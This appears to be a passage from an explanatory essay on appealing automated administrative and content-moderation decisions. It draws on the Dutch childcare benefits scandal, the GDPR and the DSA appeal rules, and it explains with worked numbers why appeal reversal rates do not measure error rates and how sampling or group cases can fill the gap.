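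The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of a group of families in 2017, and in 2019 an advisory committee chaired by Piet Hein Donner found institutional bias in the department's handling of them. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and criticised parliament and the courts as well as the government. The cabinet resigned the following month. The Council of State later acknowledged that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long.

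Article 22 would probably not have helped these parents much, because an official reviewed the selected claims. They might have argued, following SCHUFA, that officials drew strongly on the score, but even if they had won on that point, they would still have owed the full debt. An explanation under Article 86 could have revealed the role of nationality. To remove the debt, they needed a reviewer who was free to reject the all-or-nothing reading.

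### Appeals against content moderation

Online platforms handle far more appeals than benefits offices do. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users why they removed a post or suspended an account, and whether they used automation. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Platforms may use software to help handle complaints, but qualified staff must supervise, and software alone may not decide the outcome.

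A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21. The platform usually pays the fees. The body can conclude that the platform's classifier and staff were wrong, but its ruling doesn't bind the platform. Users can also go to court.

The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own systems over roughly two years, and that platforms had reversed nearly 50 million of them (about 30%). It also reported that independent bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

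These figures show that appeals often succeed and that very few disputes go outside the platform. They don't show how accurate automated moderation is, because the totals combine automated decisions with human ones. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the platform misjudged the post. The user may have explained the context for the first time, and some dispute bodies rule for the user by default if the platform does not send them the content.

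The difference between 30% and 52% also doesn't show that independent reviewers are more lenient. They only see cases from users who lost their first complaint and persisted, and those cases may be unusually strong.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose the benefits office refuses 1,000 claims. Fifty claimants appeal, and reviewers reverse 30 of the refusals, a reversal rate of 60%. If the reviewers are always right, 30 of the refusals were wrong and 20 were correct, but nobody has examined the other 950. The office could therefore have made anywhere from 30 errors (3%), if all 950 were correct, to 980 (98%), if all were wrong.

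More accurate reviewers would hardly narrow this range, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from people who did not appeal. If the reviewers were wrong in up to five of the 50 appeals, in either direction, the error rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 98.5%, which is only slightly wider than if the reviewers were always right.

The reversal rate can be high even when the error rate is low. The table compares two invented offices that each refuse 1,000 claims and whose reviewers make no mistakes.

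| Office | Wrong refusals | Appeals by people wrongly refused | Appeals by people correctly refused | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 18 | 62.5% |
| B | 400 | 20 | 30 | 40% |

Office B makes four times as many errors but has the lower reversal rate, because people it wrongly refuses seldom appeal. Perhaps its letters are harder to understand. Office A could lower its reversal rate without correcting any decisions, by making it harder for people with good cases to appeal. A manager rewarded for a low reversal rate would have a reason to do this.

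The office can estimate its error rate by checking some of the refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose it draws 100 of the 950 at random and reviewers find 10 wrong. That implies about 95 errors among the 950. Adding the 30 already known gives 125, or 12.5% of all refusals. Allowing for chance in the sample, the error rate is probably between 8% and 20%. At 20 minutes a claim, this check takes about 33 hours of staff time, compared with about 317 hours for all 950.

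The estimate still depends on how the reviewers read the rule. Before October 2019, a Dutch official could have checked a random sample of repayment demands and marked almost all of them correct.

### Who has to complain

Huang and Grote point out that a person who contests a decision has to find the error, whereas developers and authorities have to show that the model is reliable in general. An office that relies on appeals to correct its model therefore shifts some of its quality control onto claimants, who have less information and less time. People who are ill, in debt or unable to read the decision letter easily are especially likely to miss an appeal deadline.

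Some people have good reason not to appeal even if they expect to win. Suppose a claimant has lost €400 and thinks she has a 60% chance of getting it back. An appeal would bring her €240 on average, but if it takes two days of unpaid leave at €130 a day, she expects to lose €20 by appealing. If the same mistake affects 1,000 households, they lose €400,000 in total, but none of them has a financial reason to challenge it alone.

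Free advice and simpler forms would make a challenge easier for each household, but a group can share the work and expense of a single challenge among everyone affected. In 2020 a coalition of Dutch civil society groups, joined by a trade union federation, won a case against SyRI, a government system that linked databases to flag possible benefit fraud. The Hague District Court did not require any claimant to prove that SyRI had misjudged her. It found that the legislation behind the system violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked.

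The GDPR also lets people authorise non-profit organisations to complain on their behalf, and member states can allow such organisations to act without a mandate. Data protection authorities can also investigate on their own initiative. For example, the Dutch authority made its finding on nationality without needing a parent to show that nationality had changed her score, though it published the finding seven years after the model came into use.

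A successful group case may still leave individuals without money. The "anti-test-case rule" in British benefits law generally stops other claimants from using a new ruling by a court or senior tribunal to recover payments for the period before it. If the carer won such a ruling, other carers might get the right payment from that date but nothing for earlier years. The Dutch government went further after the scandal and offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. Parents still had to come forward, but they did not have to prove every loss first.

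An office could spare claimants the need to appeal by reviewing decisions on its own initiative. It could have a person hear every household before a cut takes effect, or check a random sample and then search for similar cases. If a sample of 100 refusals included several carers, the office could find every file that mentions care for a disabled relative and reopen those claims. This would help people who never complained, but only if their files record the caring. Otherwise, the office has to write to claimants and ask whether they care for someone.

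Reviewers who must follow the office's reading of "couple" will confirm the carers' cuts, however many files they review. The office could refer the disputed reading to a tribunal, pay the carers at the single rate until the tribunal rules, and apply the ruling to all of them. A household whose dispute concerns its own facts, such as whether two former partners have separated, would still need to appeal individually.
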